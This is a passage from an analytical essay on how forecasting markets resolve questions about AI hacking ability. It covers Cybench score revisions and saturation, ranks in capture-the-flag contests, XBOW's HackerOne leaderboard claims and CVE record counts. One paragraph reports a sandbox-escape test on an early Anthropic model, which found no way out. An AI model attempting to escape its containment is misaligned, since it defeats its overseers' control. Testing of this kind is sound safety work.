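The options in the table leave gaps, such as at 61% and 74%. A score on 40 tasks can't fall into a gap, because each task is worth 2.5 points and the options cover every multiple of 2.5. But the survey's median forecast of 62% falls into one, and so could a company's result if it ran fewer than 40 tasks.

Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks on Claude Opus 4.5, the model that decided the question, citing infrastructure and time constraints for the missing one. It reported a score of 0.82 in the model's system card, a report on abilities and risks released with the model in November 2025. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the result was 32 out of 39.

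The question covers the original 40 tasks, so a resolver has to decide how to treat the missing one. Leaving it out gives 32/39, or 82.1%. Counting it as a failure gives 32/40, or 80%, and counting it as a success gives 33/40, or 82.5%. AI Digest's 82% matches the first method, which is equivalent to assuming the model would have done as well on the missing task as on the others.

All three answers fall within Manifold's 75% to 85% option, so its traders had no reason to dispute which was correct. On a numeric question, the three are different outcomes. The choice among them would barely change the score of someone who had forecast 62%, but it would matter for a forecaster who had put most of their probability between 81% and 83%.

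Manifold's traders were also lucky with the number. If Opus 4.5 had solved two more tasks, its result would have fallen into a gap:

| Solved out of 39 | Missing task left out | Counted as failed | Counted as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 61.5%, in a gap | 60%: "50% to 60%" | 62.5%: "62.5% to 72.5%" |
| 29 | 74.4%, in a gap | 72.5%: "62.5% to 72.5%" | 75%: "75% to 85%" |
| 32 (actual) | 82.1%: "75% to 85%" | 80%: "75% to 85%" | 82.5%: "75% to 85%" |
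| 34 | 87.2%, in a gap | 85%: "75% to 85%" | 87.5%: "87.5% to 97.5%" |

The task counts printed beside the percentages would have helped, since 34 solved tasks is within "30–34 tasks". But a trader who held the next option up could have argued that 87.2% is closer to 87.5% than to 85%, and that the model would probably have solved the missing task too. A score of 39 out of 39 would have been just as hard to resolve, because it is 100% of the tasks that Anthropic ran but doesn't match "100% (40 tasks)".

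The problem nearly arose with the previous leading score. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of 37 tasks with ten attempts each, or about 28.3 tasks. The number isn't whole because Anthropic reports an expected share, calculated from repeated trials. The model's score out of 40 would have been 71% if it had failed the three missing tasks and 78% if it had solved them, and those scores fall under different answer options.

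A trader on Manifold thought that Sonnet 4.5 had solved 30 tasks, though they found the source "a bit unclear". They argued that the true number must be at least that high, because Anthropic had left out the other three tasks for technical reasons rather than difficulty. The argument is sensible if the model solved 30, but if the figure was 28.3, the three omitted tasks could leave the total on either side of the question's threshold. The dispute became irrelevant when Opus 4.5 came out a few weeks later.

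### One model, several scores

Anthropic's 0.82 is an average pass@1, the average chance of solving a task in a single attempt. Describing it as 32 out of 39 is convenient but not quite accurate, because a model could get the same score by solving 32 tasks every time and the other seven never, or by solving each of the 39 about four times in five.

The question allowed ten attempts. A pass@10 score can't be lower than a pass@1 score for the same model and tasks, and it is usually higher. Sonnet 4.5 gained about 16 points from the extra attempts. Opus 4.5 had less room to improve, but solving three more tasks at least once in ten tries would have brought it to 35 solved tasks and moved the Manifold answer up to "87.5% to 97.5%". The published 82% was therefore probably lower than the best score possible under the question's rules. A resolver could still defend using it by pointing out that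 nobody had shown that ten attempts would meet the cost limit.

Anthropic also revised the figure after the question's deadline. In February 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed Opus 4.5 at 0.79, this time on 37 tasks. In April, the card for Claude Mythos Preview used 35 tasks, and Anthropic warned that its numbers might not match earlier ones because it had found that its grading software had marked some correct answers as wrong. The web page *Cybench*, which transcribes that card's chart, lists Opus 4.5 at 0.89.

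The same model has had scores of 82%, 79% and 89%. The latest score means it solved about 31 of 35 tasks on a single attempt, so its score on the full 40 could be anywhere from 78% to 90%. Under the criteria, the question resolves to the best score "as of December 31st 2025". If that means the best score published by then, 82% is right. If it means how well the best system of 2025 could do, the later correction counts, and a different option might be correct. Metaculus tells its question writers to choose between these readings in advance, but Manifold's criteria for this question don't specify one.

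A question with a single threshold is even more sensitive to such changes. Metaculus' *When will 80% accuracy be achieved on Cybench* concerns an Anthropic model on the scale of Claude Opus 4. If Opus 4.5 is on that scale, it reached 80% in November 2025 by its first published score. It reached exactly 80% if one counts it as solving 32 of the original 40 tasks, and it fell short by the February revision. The resolver's choice of score could delay the date by about three months, to the release of Opus 4.6.

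### What happened when models solved everything

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Cybench became saturated within weeks of the question's deadline. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of 37 tasks with one attempt and all of them within 30 attempts, and Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated. Anthropic also called it saturated for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 90% with one attempt and all of them within 30.

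Mythos Preview then solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the abilities of leading models, and that the company was considering whether to stop reporting CTF results. Dean's forecast of 100% by December 2026 came true about eight months early, at least on those tasks.

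A model with a perfect Cybench score could still fail at some hacking tasks. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a well-configured, fully patched sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a program) to escape, and it found no new way out. With the score already perfect, Cybench couldn't measure how far the model was from escaping such a sandbox, or whether its successor was any closer.

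Saturation also changes what forecasters are predicting. If a question asked when an AI will solve all 40 original tasks, Anthropic's perfect results on 35 of them would establish a score of only 87.5%. Few people would doubt that a current model could solve the other five, so forecasters would mostly be predicting whether somebody bothers to get those tasks running and publish the results, a procedural matter like the one the credit market ended up measuring.

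The survey's organisers launched a 2026 edition. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists its subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. Uplift usually means how much AI adds to what people can do, and unlike the score on a 40-task test, it has no maximum. The new survey closed on 25 January, shortly before Anthropic declared Cybench saturated, so repeating the old question would have left forecasters almost nothing to predict.

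In a separate set of predictions for 2026, Cotra also chose measures that can keep rising. One is an index from Epoch AI that combines 37 benchmarks and can add new ones. Another, from the testing organisation METR, is how long a human expert would need for the programming tasks that a model can complete half the time. But these measures can also run out of hard enough tasks. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that METR's measure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and pointed out that METR would need to write new tasks to measure this accurately.

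### A benchmark that wasn't on the list

Anthropic now considers another benchmark, CyberGym, more informative than Cybench. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The model gets a rough description of the flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. Mythos Preview scored 83% with one attempt per task, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

CyberGym became the main evidence in a Manifold market that wasn't about hacking. *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model* asked whether a group of cooperating AI agents would beat the best single model before July 2026. The criteria accept a published result on "any recognized benchmark" and name four in brackets: MMLU, HumanEval, SWE-bench and GPQA. These test general knowledge, programming and science.

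In May 2026 a trader bought Yes shares after Microsoft reported that MDASH, a system of more than 100 agents, had scored 88.45% on CyberGym. Mythos had scored 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 81.8%. The trader called MDASH's result a "direct hit" on the criteria, but CyberGym isn't one of the four benchmarks named there. The result probably counts if those four are examples, but not if they are a complete list. The word "any" suggests they are examples, and CyberGym is well enough known that most resolvers would probably accept it.

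The same sentence has a second problem. Its brackets define the best single model as "GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini", but GPT-4o was two years old by then and no longer OpenAI's best model. If the list is complete, a multi-agent system doesn't have to beat GPT-5.5. The title also says the benchmark must be "live", but the criteria don't repeat or explain the word. CyberGym's tasks are a fixed set of old flaws, so a strict reader could argue that it isn't live.

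The trader estimated a 95% chance of a Yes when the market price was 82%. They attributed the gap to the resolver's discretion over what "publicly outperform" and "live benchmark" mean, and bought fewer shares because of that discretion. The market price was later 89%, with three traders.

None of the Cybench question's protections apply to this market. It has no limit on attempts or cost, and both make a large difference on CyberGym. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 with a budget of $2 per vulnerability, the model reproduced 28.9% of them. With 30 attempts and no such limit, it reproduced 66.7%. A system with 100 agents might beat a single model because the agents work well together or just because it does more computing, and the market's terms allow either. Someone who reads the market's price as a forecast about teamwork between AI systems could therefore be badly misled. A cost limit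 like the one in the Cybench question would have removed much of the ambiguity.

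## Questions on winning a hacking contest or topping a bug bounty ranking

A benchmark score stops being informative once models reach the maximum, as they did on Cybench, but a rank avoids that problem because somebody always comes first however good the entrants are. The organiser usually publishes the result too, so whoever resolves the question needn't rely on the company that built the AI. However, a rank only gives an entrant's position relative to its opponents, which in AI hacking have ranged from some of the world's best human teams to other machines alone.

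Manifold and Metaculus appear never to have asked whether an AI will win a CTF or lead HackerOne's rankings. The nearest example is Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which asked whether an AI would reach a gold medal score on the problems of the 2025 contest. The AI had to keep to the human competitors' time limits, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest's end. An AI could qualify even if the organisers didn't let machines enter.

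No fixed score earns a medal in a CTF, so whether an AI wins depends on how the other entrants score. The question has to specify which entrants are compared, when the standings are read, who or what counts as the entrant, and how much human help the AI may have. Each of these choices would have changed the answer for at least one contest since early 2025.

### The field of entrants

In March 2025 the training company Hack The Box and the research group Palisade ran a 48-hour contest called AI vs Human. Its 20 challenges covered only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Petrov and Volkov (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that they chose tasks an agent could do on its own machine. They set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's agents would solve about half. The best AI team solved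 19 challenges and came 20th. It used CAI, an agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics.

Sources describe that result differently. CAI finished in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered and in the top 13% of the 158 that solved anything. Anthropic, whose Claude came 30th, counts 161 teams. Alias Robotics counts 163 and ranks CAI 21st (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, *Cybersecurity AI*, 2025). The organiser, Hack The Box, places CAI 20th in one paragraph of *AI vs Human* (2025) and "just outside the top 20" in another.

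If a question had asked whether an AI would make the top 20, people arguing for Yes and for No could both have quoted the organiser. The other figures suggest 20th place, since 19 human teams solved every challenge. A resolver would have had to work that out or check the scoreboard.

Percentages are even easier to dispute. A week later CAI came 859th in Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box contest. That put it in the top 10.6% of the 8,129 registered teams, or the top 21.5% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge. A question with a 10% threshold would resolve No on either count, but the best-known report of the event, by Petrov and Volkov, supports a Yes because it calls this a top-10% result.

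An AI is certain to win some contests because only AIs can enter. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won. Before the final, a forecaster could have been sure that an AI would win, though not which team's.

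Other organisers ban AI or rank it separately. LakeCTF's organisers banned AI at an in-person final, according to EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts the contest. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) describes separate AI and No-AI scoreboards at the 2026 contest run by Hackfest, a security event. If a question accepts first place in "any major CTF", an AI can satisfy it by coming first on a scoreboard that excludes unaided humans.

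AI and human teams competed in separate fields on the same challenges at Neurogrid, a Hack The Box contest in November 2025. Alias Robotics reports that CAI came first among 155 AI teams, captured 41 of 45 flags and won $50,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the top human team completed all 36 challenges, while the best AI team completed 32. The totals probably differ because one challenge can contain several flags.

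### The moment of measurement

Airbnb held an invitation-only contest for technology companies in June 2025, with about 180 teams of up to five people. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was in 4th place. Over the next two days it solved two more and finished 39th. Anthropic published both ranks, and either could support an accurate headline. A question such as "Will an AI reach the top five in a corporate hacking contest?" would resolve Yes if a temporary position counts and No if only the final scoreboard does.

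CAI's record has the same pattern, but one of its results has been reported as two different ranks. In October 2025 it entered the security firm Dragos's 48-hour contest on industrial control systems, against more than 1,000 teams. According to *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), the agent led between hours 7 and 8, its operators paused it at hour 24, and it finished sixth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later reviewed the year's contests and listed Dragos among the events where CAI achieved "Rank #1", although their table also gives the final rank.

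They attribute the drop to the pause, but the pause may not have made much difference. CAI had already stopped scoring at 20.3 hours, with 32 of 34 challenges solved. One of the remaining two was never solved, and only the top three teams solved the other. To climb much further, CAI would have had to solve a challenge it had already tried and failed to solve.

The teams in fourth and fifth place had the same listed score as CAI, 18,900 points. But the listed scores leave out deductions for hints, and CAI's operators had taken every available hint for research purposes, which probably also lowered its rank. A forecaster who understood CAI's abilities perfectly could still have mispredicted its final rank without knowing how its operators planned to run it.

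Stopping an agent early can greatly lower its final rank. CAI was 22nd in Cyber Apocalypse when its operators stopped it after three hours. The contest continued for days, and 837 teams overtook it.

Some published ranks are estimates of how a team would have placed under different conditions. At the AI vs Human contest, the Anthropic employee responsible for Claude started it 32 minutes late. Speed affected the standings, so Anthropic recalculated the result as if Claude had started on time, which moved it from 30th to 22nd. Anthropic also says Claude would have been the best AI team, but this seems inconsistent with the organisers' figures, which put the AI team CAI 20th.

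*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) ranks agents that weren't on the scoreboard. The researchers ran 12 combinations of agent and model on a contest's challenges and compared the scores with those of the top ten human teams. The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place. It cost $95.32 to run and took about four hours, calculated by adding up the time spent on each challenge.

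This is useful evidence of ability, and the Manifold question about the Mathematical Olympiad would have accepted something like it. But the agent didn't compete live, and the researchers chose how to time it. Such results should probably count for a question that requires an AI to "perform at the level of" a top team, but not for one that requires it to "place" in a contest.

### The entrant

In 2026 it became hard to distinguish human teams from AI teams. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes the contest at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference. In 2025 an Include Security team member playing alone came fifth, and only the winners came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, and the top ten had fully automated the process.

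Their software monitored the contest's website, started several agents on each new challenge, and submitted a flag as soon as an agent found one. The winning team ran different models in parallel, with a small, fast one for the easiest challenges, a slower one for the hard ones, and another to pass findings between them and prompt any agent that seemed stuck.

It is hard to say whether an AI won. The winning software did most of what people used to do in a CTF, but the scoreboard listed the team of people who built the software and could collect the $1,500 prize. The answer is almost certainly Yes if "an AI system wins" means that an AI did most of the solving, but it is No if the entrant itself has to be an AI.

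Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul, admitted an "AI hacker" to its July 2026 final, where it came 18th in the general division, according to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. The same report also credits strategies for combining several AI models with helping to decide who won. A resolver who checked only the entrant labelled as an AI would have missed the use of AI at the top of the ranking.

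Hack The Box tried to count the agents at its main 2026 contest for companies. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one account designated for an agent. But the 93 agent accounts produced only 4.6% of the points awarded across the whole event, and about half of them were inactive. These figures could support a claim that AI was on most of the leading teams or a claim that it scored hardly any of the points. They probably also miss any player who pasted a puzzle into a chatbot from an ordinary account.

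The size of an entrant can be just as unclear. In a 2026 cyberdefence contest for American college students, Anthropic's team competed against ten student teams and came seventh. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that each student team had eight members, while Anthropic used up to 32 agents. On a strict reading, a question about "an AI agent" could exclude Anthropic's team, although its agents were probably all copies of the same few models. Wording the question as "an AI system" would avoid the problem.

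### Human help

At AI vs Human, an Anthropic employee started Claude late and then went back to moving boxes, while Claude read the challenge files and submitted its own flags. That is about as little help as an AI entrant can have, since someone always has to register it and start it. Anthropic's staff helped much more during part of PicoCTF, a contest for high school students, when a researcher typed details of the challenges into Claude's ordinary chat website and discussed them with it. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams, and the scoreboard doesn't separate the points it earned by itself from those it earned in conversation.

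CAI at Dragos was somewhere in between. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe it as automated but "not fully autonomous", because people had to fetch the challenges, submit the flags and provide minimal hints. Fetching and submitting are clerical tasks that shouldn't count against an AI's ability, and they seem to have slowed CAI down, since its makers blame manual steps for a poor first hour. But a hint can contain part of the solution. If a question requires an "autonomous" entrant without defining the term, the resolver has to decide whether both kinds of help disqualify an entrant, or only hints.

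Organisers can also help an AI by giving it an easier contest. In early 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in two rounds of a college cyberdefence competition in which teams protect a network from live attackers. Claude came 10th of 28 in the qualifying round, but the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. It came 6th of 9 in the regional round, where only the students had to defend physical equipment such as security cameras. Neither rank is a fair comparison with the human teams, but someone who saw only the scoreboard wouldn't know that.

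### What winning at DEF CON could mean

DEF CON is an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, and its capture-the-flag (CTF) contest is probably the most prestigious in the world. Forecasters who want a milestone for superhuman hacking might ask, "Will an AI win at DEF CON by the end of 2026?" The question has at least four possible answers, depending on which contest the writer meant.

DEF CON's main CTF is a live attack-and-defence contest. A team that included Carnegie Mellon students and alumni won it for the fourth year in a row in August 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's hacking team wins fourth straight, record ninth overall DEF CON* (2025). A year later Team Blue Water, with nine participants from Georgia Tech, took first place with 578,103 points. A question on whether an AI entrant would win the main contest would resolve No for both years.

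DARPA announced the winner of its AI Cyber Challenge at DEF CON 2025, so a question on whether an AI will "win at DEF CON" resolves Yes if that contest counts. DEF CON 2026 hosted AI Village's *HalCTF*, in which people enter agents that attack the challenges autonomously, so an AI was certain to win, as in DARPA's contest. At the same conference, the South Korean security company AUTOCRYPT beat 83 teams in a car-hacking contest by combining AI analysis with its experts' judgement (AUTOCRYPT, 2026). That win resolves the question Yes only if a team of humans using AI counts.

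Adding the words "the main CTF" would remove most of this ambiguity, but it wouldn't settle how the question resolves if a human team relies heavily on agents. AI had a poor record in the main contest until recently. When Claude entered the qualifier in April 2025, it solved no challenges. Include Security wrote that language models helped greatly with two challenges at that year's conference and weren't much use on the others. A year later, the firm still thought that AI couldn't solve most DEF CON challenges by itself. Models have since improved enough that this assessment may be out of date.

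### XBOW's first place on HackerOne

A contest ends, but a bug bounty ranking keeps changing, and XBOW's rise shows how much that matters. HackerOne awards reputation points for the flaws people report, based on how many there are and how complex they are. In June 2025 XBOW announced that its automated tester had reached first place on the platform's United States leaderboard. The company's post, XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, says that the tester had submitted nearly 1,060 reports and gives the status of most of them:

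| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged: acknowledged, but mostly not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The number of confirmed flaws depends on what "confirmed" means. The recipients had fixed 130 and accepted 433, or 41% of the total, if triaged reports count as accepted. One could argue for 641 by including duplicates, which normally describe real flaws that someone else reported first. Elsewhere in the post, XBOW says that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which doesn't fit its own figures. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives 285 vulnerabilities. These differences don't affect the rank, but they would matter to a question that required a minimum number of valid reports as well as first place.

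The company later made a bigger claim. In the summary of *XBOW on HackerOne*, published in August 2025, Waisman (2025) wrote that XBOW had reached first place on the "global leaderboards". In the body of the post, Waisman wrote more specifically that it came first globally in the second quarter. That quarter ended on 30 June, but Waisman dates the achievement to the week before the post. The ranking for a finished quarter may still change as companies review old reports, or the wording may just be loose.

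"Will an AI top HackerOne's leaderboard before July 2025?" would have been difficult to resolve. On the American leaderboard, the answer was clearly Yes, since the AI XBOW had reached first place. On the global leaderboard, the answer would probably have been No at the deadline, but a claim followed in August that XBOW had won the relevant quarter. A resolver who had already answered No would then have had to decide whether a late change to a quarterly ranking counts. On an all-time ranking, XBOW might not have come first.

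HackerOne also split its rankings into individuals and companies after other participants complained about having to compete with a venture-funded company. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins explained that XBOW was a company with several people behind it. He didn't object to the AI, since many individual hackers use AI too. If a long-running question names "the HackerOne leaderboard", a resolver must now choose between two leaderboards. An AI could come first on the individuals' board only through a person's account, which would reopen the argument about BSidesSF.

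XBOW's staff did some of the work, although the company describes its tester as needing "no human input". They helped to interpret each bounty programme's rules, which software can't always read. One programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners. Staff also built a scoring system to pick out promising targets, and the security team reviewed each report before the company submitted it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required.

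XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that people were involved mainly at the start, when they gave the tester a web address and sometimes login details, and at the end, when they checked what it found. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers might adjust the system. Whether this disqualifies XBOW depends on which steps the question requires the AI to do alone. The AI seems to have found the flaws by itself, so it would meet a discovery requirement like the one Terminator2 adopted for its CVE market. It would fail any rule against human review, as would every other AI that complied with HackerOne's policy.

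### Four wordings against the record

Suppose four people each wrote a question about an AI reaching the top of a scoreboard. The first question sets no further conditions. The second accepts a top-five place at any time, provided that humans are on the same scoreboard. The third and fourth require first place at the close, and the fourth also rules out human help after the start. The table shows how each question would resolve after each event.

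| Event | Wins a contest or tops a ranking | Top five at any time, against humans | First at the close, against humans | First at the close, against humans, with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Human, March 2025 | No, unless first among AI teams counts | No: CAI's best reported rank was 6th | No: 20th | No |
| Airbnb, June 2025 | No | Yes: Claude was 4th after an hour | No: 39th | No |
| XBOW on HackerOne, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Depends on the board, and on whether a quarter has a "close" | No: staff reviewed the reports |
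| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Yes | No: only machines entered | No | No |
| Dragos, October 2025 | No, unless a temporary lead counts | Yes: CAI led at hours 7–8 | No: 6th | No |
| Neurogrid, November 2025 | Yes, among AI teams | No: humans had a separate field | No | No |
| BSidesSF, 2026 | Yes, if a team running agents counts as an AI | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Probably No |

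The AI Cyber Challenge meets only the loosest wording. Airbnb meets only the wording that accepts a temporary place. So "an AI did well in a hacking contest in 2025" could resolve Yes because of an event that another forecaster would consider irrelevant.

BSidesSF comes closest to satisfying the strictest wording, but it probably fails. The agents struggled with a few puzzles about finding information in public sources, yet 16 teams solved everything, so people presumably helped with those puzzles. A resolver could still reasonably treat that help as a minor exception. The wording would be clearer if it set a minimum share of points that the AI must earn without help, although few contests publish the figures needed to check this.

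### Whether a first place measures skill

Even if everyone agrees on who came first, a high rank may reflect volume or spending more than ability. The harshest criticism of XBOW's record is a LessWrong post, *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* (2026). Its author is a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field, and so has relevant knowledge but also a competitive reason to criticize XBOW. They point out that XBOW led in reputation but not in earnings, and had made less than $40,000 since opening its account in February 2024. They also cite a colleague's finding that about 90% of its score came from cross-site scripting, a common website flaw that software can easily test for.

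HackerOne's co-founder, Prins, made a milder version of the same criticism, telling CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excel in volume but not yet in business impact. XBOW's own figures partly support this. Over 90 days, programme owners rated 589 of its reports medium or low in severity and 296, about a third of the total, high or critical. The ranking doesn't show which group put XBOW in first place.

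When several teams in a CTF solve every challenge, the fastest wins, and a team can go faster by paying to run more agents. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, argues that CTF leaderboards increasingly measure how much AI a team can afford. At BSidesSF, a member of Include Security's team could solve almost every challenge with a $100-a-month Claude subscription and a one-line prompt, but that wasn't nearly enough to reach the top ten. So a cheap setup could show that AI had mastered the contest, while the final ranking mostly separated teams of the same ability.

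Debono's firm, OtterSec, has set aside $100,000 for contests that might avoid this. In one experiment, teams had to take apart a shooting game and write programs that beat the other teams' programs. Nobody can finish such a challenge, so some solutions are always better than others. Winning such a contest would be stronger evidence of skill, although a richer team could still try more ideas.

Ranks have the advantage of being public, dated and awarded by someone other than the AI's maker. Forecasters can also check the standings before the deadline and update their forecasts. Nobody seriously disputes that XBOW led the US leaderboard in June 2025, though its rank may be weak evidence that AI can replace a good security researcher. By contrast, the market on AI discoveries needed a clarification about whose account of a discovery counted, and one model's Cybench score changed twice after the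 question's deadline.

This defence is convincing about resolution, but it doesn't make the rank a good measure of ability. HackerOne's rank is also less transparent than it looks, because most of XBOW's reports are hidden. A rank suits a question writer who wants a fact that people can agree on, but a contest with new challenges, strong human opponents and scoring that rewards difficulty more than speed is a better way to find out how good AI is at hacking.

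Forecasters also have to predict who will enter. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking AI to its 2025 contest, and Petrov and Volkov report that none accepted, though Alias Robotics approached the organisers on its own initiative. XBOW stopped trying to climb HackerOne's rankings in August 2025, once it thought it had proved its point. When the LessWrong post appeared in early 2026, mostly the same freelancers still topped bug bounty leaderboards, even though AI models had improved considerably. An AI company whose model could win DEF CON's main contest might decide it had better uses for the model, and the question would resolve No.

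## Questions that count published vulnerabilities

Anyone can count the records in the CVE catalogue without deciding who found each flaw. If AI systems get better at finding flaws, the total should rise, so a forecaster could in principle use it to track that improvement. One Manifold user created several markets on the total for 2025 and 2026. In the first, traders agreed on the count but argued about which answer it matched.

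### A market with two titles

In April 2025, MrBeastly asked in a Manifold market titled *CyberSecurity* how much the number of published CVE records would "increase in 2025". The resolution source was the metrics page on the CVE Program's website. MrBeastly added a note that people expected AI coding agents to reach "PhD+ level" and lead the world in competitive programming by the end of the year, without explaining how this would affect the count. Better agents could raise it by finding old flaws or by writing a lot of flawed new code, or lower it by fixing flaws before release.

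The answer options used the 2024 total of 40,077 records as a base. The lowest three were "50% (<20,038)", "100% (<40,077, same at 2024)" and "200% (<80,158, double of 2024)". These limits could apply to the increase over 2024 or to the 2025 total. The title supports the first reading, while "double of 2024" fits the second better. But under the second reading, the lowest option would win only if the count fell by more than half, which is odd in a market about an increase.

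MrBeastly later changed the title to ask how many records there would be in 2025 "compared to 2024", saying this better reflected the values in the options. The range labelled "100%" also changed, from below 40,077 to between 40,077 and 80,158. A trader quoted the official 2025 total from the metrics page as 48,244, which is 8,167 (20%) more than in 2024.

| Reading | Number to compare | Winner under the April 2025 labels | Winner under the edited labels |
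|---|---|---|---|
| Increase (first title) | 8,167 | "50%" | "50%" |
| Total (second title) | 48,244 | "200%" | "100%" |

The table is based on the assumption that the lowest matching option wins. Even after the edit, the "200%" label covered any total below 80,158, so a total of 48,244 technically matched two options.

Traders accused MrBeastly of changing the question without telling them and of buying the "100%" option, which the change favoured. At first, the moderator who replied thought the two titles meant the same thing, but then agreed that "+20k is different than =20k". The moderator also wrote that the logs showed changes only to the answers' phrasing, not their numbers. The numbers did stay the same, but "<40,077" had become ">40,077", which moved the actual total from one option to another.

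The original question remained in the description, and one trader cited it when asking for a resolution of "50%". The market paid out that option in full on 30 January 2026, although its last price was 71% and the "100%" option was at 22%. By the scheduled close on 31 December, the catalogue had published more than 42,000 records for the year and had no realistic chance of reaching 80,000, so the 22% almost entirely reflected uncertainty about how the market would be resolved.

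### Would the total double?

MrBeastly also asked a simpler question on Manifold, *Will code vulnerabilities (CVE records) more then double in 2025*. It used the same source and required more than 80,154 records for a Yes. In April 2025 it stood at 41%, and MrBeastly's other market had only three traders. The total rose by a fifth. As of June 2026, Accrue's *Mr Beastly* page lists the question as resolved, with a probability of 1%.

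The same page lists a version for 2026, which was then open, at 35% with 24 traders. Doubling the official 2025 total would take more than 96,488 records. By the end of May the catalogue had published about 27,000, according to monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). A Yes resolution therefore required nearly 10,000 a month for the rest of the year, compared with 6,824 in May.

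In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast a median of 59,427 CVE records for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) projected 65,632 from data up to April, including 5,593 in November.

The actual figure for November was 17,223. The year's total passed the doubling mark around the middle of that month and reached 109,348 by 5 December. If the 2026 market uses the same criteria as its predecessor, it should resolve Yes. If December matches November, the year's total will also end above the top of FIRST's interval.

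The choice of source could still have mattered for a tighter deadline. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 records on 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. A question about reaching 100,000 by 13 November would have resolved Yes using VulnCheck's count and No using CVE.ICU's.

### What else changes the total

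The number of CVE records can differ from the number of vulnerabilities. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (Jericho, 2026) compares the 48,175 records published in 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities tracked that year by VulnDB, a commercial database. Jericho wrote it for the firm that sells VulnDB, which has a commercial interest in pointing out the public catalogue's faults, but the article gives specific reasons why the counts can differ. Some researchers "farm" CVE numbers, for example by requesting a new one for each lightly redesigned copy of the same hobby program. People can also disagree on whether one disclosure describes one flaw or two. And some totals include records that the CVE programme has since rejected.

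The count also depends on the rules of the organisations that issue the numbers, which the CVE Program calls CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Linux became a CNA in February 2024 and assigns numbers to bug fixes on the principle that any bug could be a security bug, even though its developers know that some of the bugs aren't vulnerabilities. It published the third most records in 2025, behind Patchstack, which mostly covers WordPress plugins, and VulDB, a separate database that takes submissions from the public. The 20% rise that year mostly reflected how such organisations work rather than progress in AI.

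A question about "2025 CVEs" could count records with 2025 in their number or records published in 2025. The year in the number may also differ from the year the flaw was disclosed, which the catalogue doesn't track. CNAs often publish records in batches, and a large batch at the end of December could decide a close question. On 25 March 2026, for example, Patchstack, Linux and Apple together published 451 of the day's 619 records.

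It was hard to tell whether published vulnerabilities rose in early 2026 because more were being discovered or because record-keeping had changed. Gamblin found that GitHub issued 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, and that VulnCheck issued 837, up from 26. Their combined increase of 4,339 records was about the same as the whole catalogue's net increase on Epoch AI's figures. Gamblin's explanation is that GitHub was assigning CVE numbers to old notices that had never had one, and VulnCheck was numbering flaws nobody else had claimed.

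In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity (2026) instead attributes much of GitHub's increase to AI. Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, quotes a member of GitHub's team who said that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. These figures rule out one prolific person or tool as the cause, but not Gamblin's explanation, because a backlog of old notices would also be spread across many projects and reporters. Both explanations could be partly right, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

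### The spike in severe flaws

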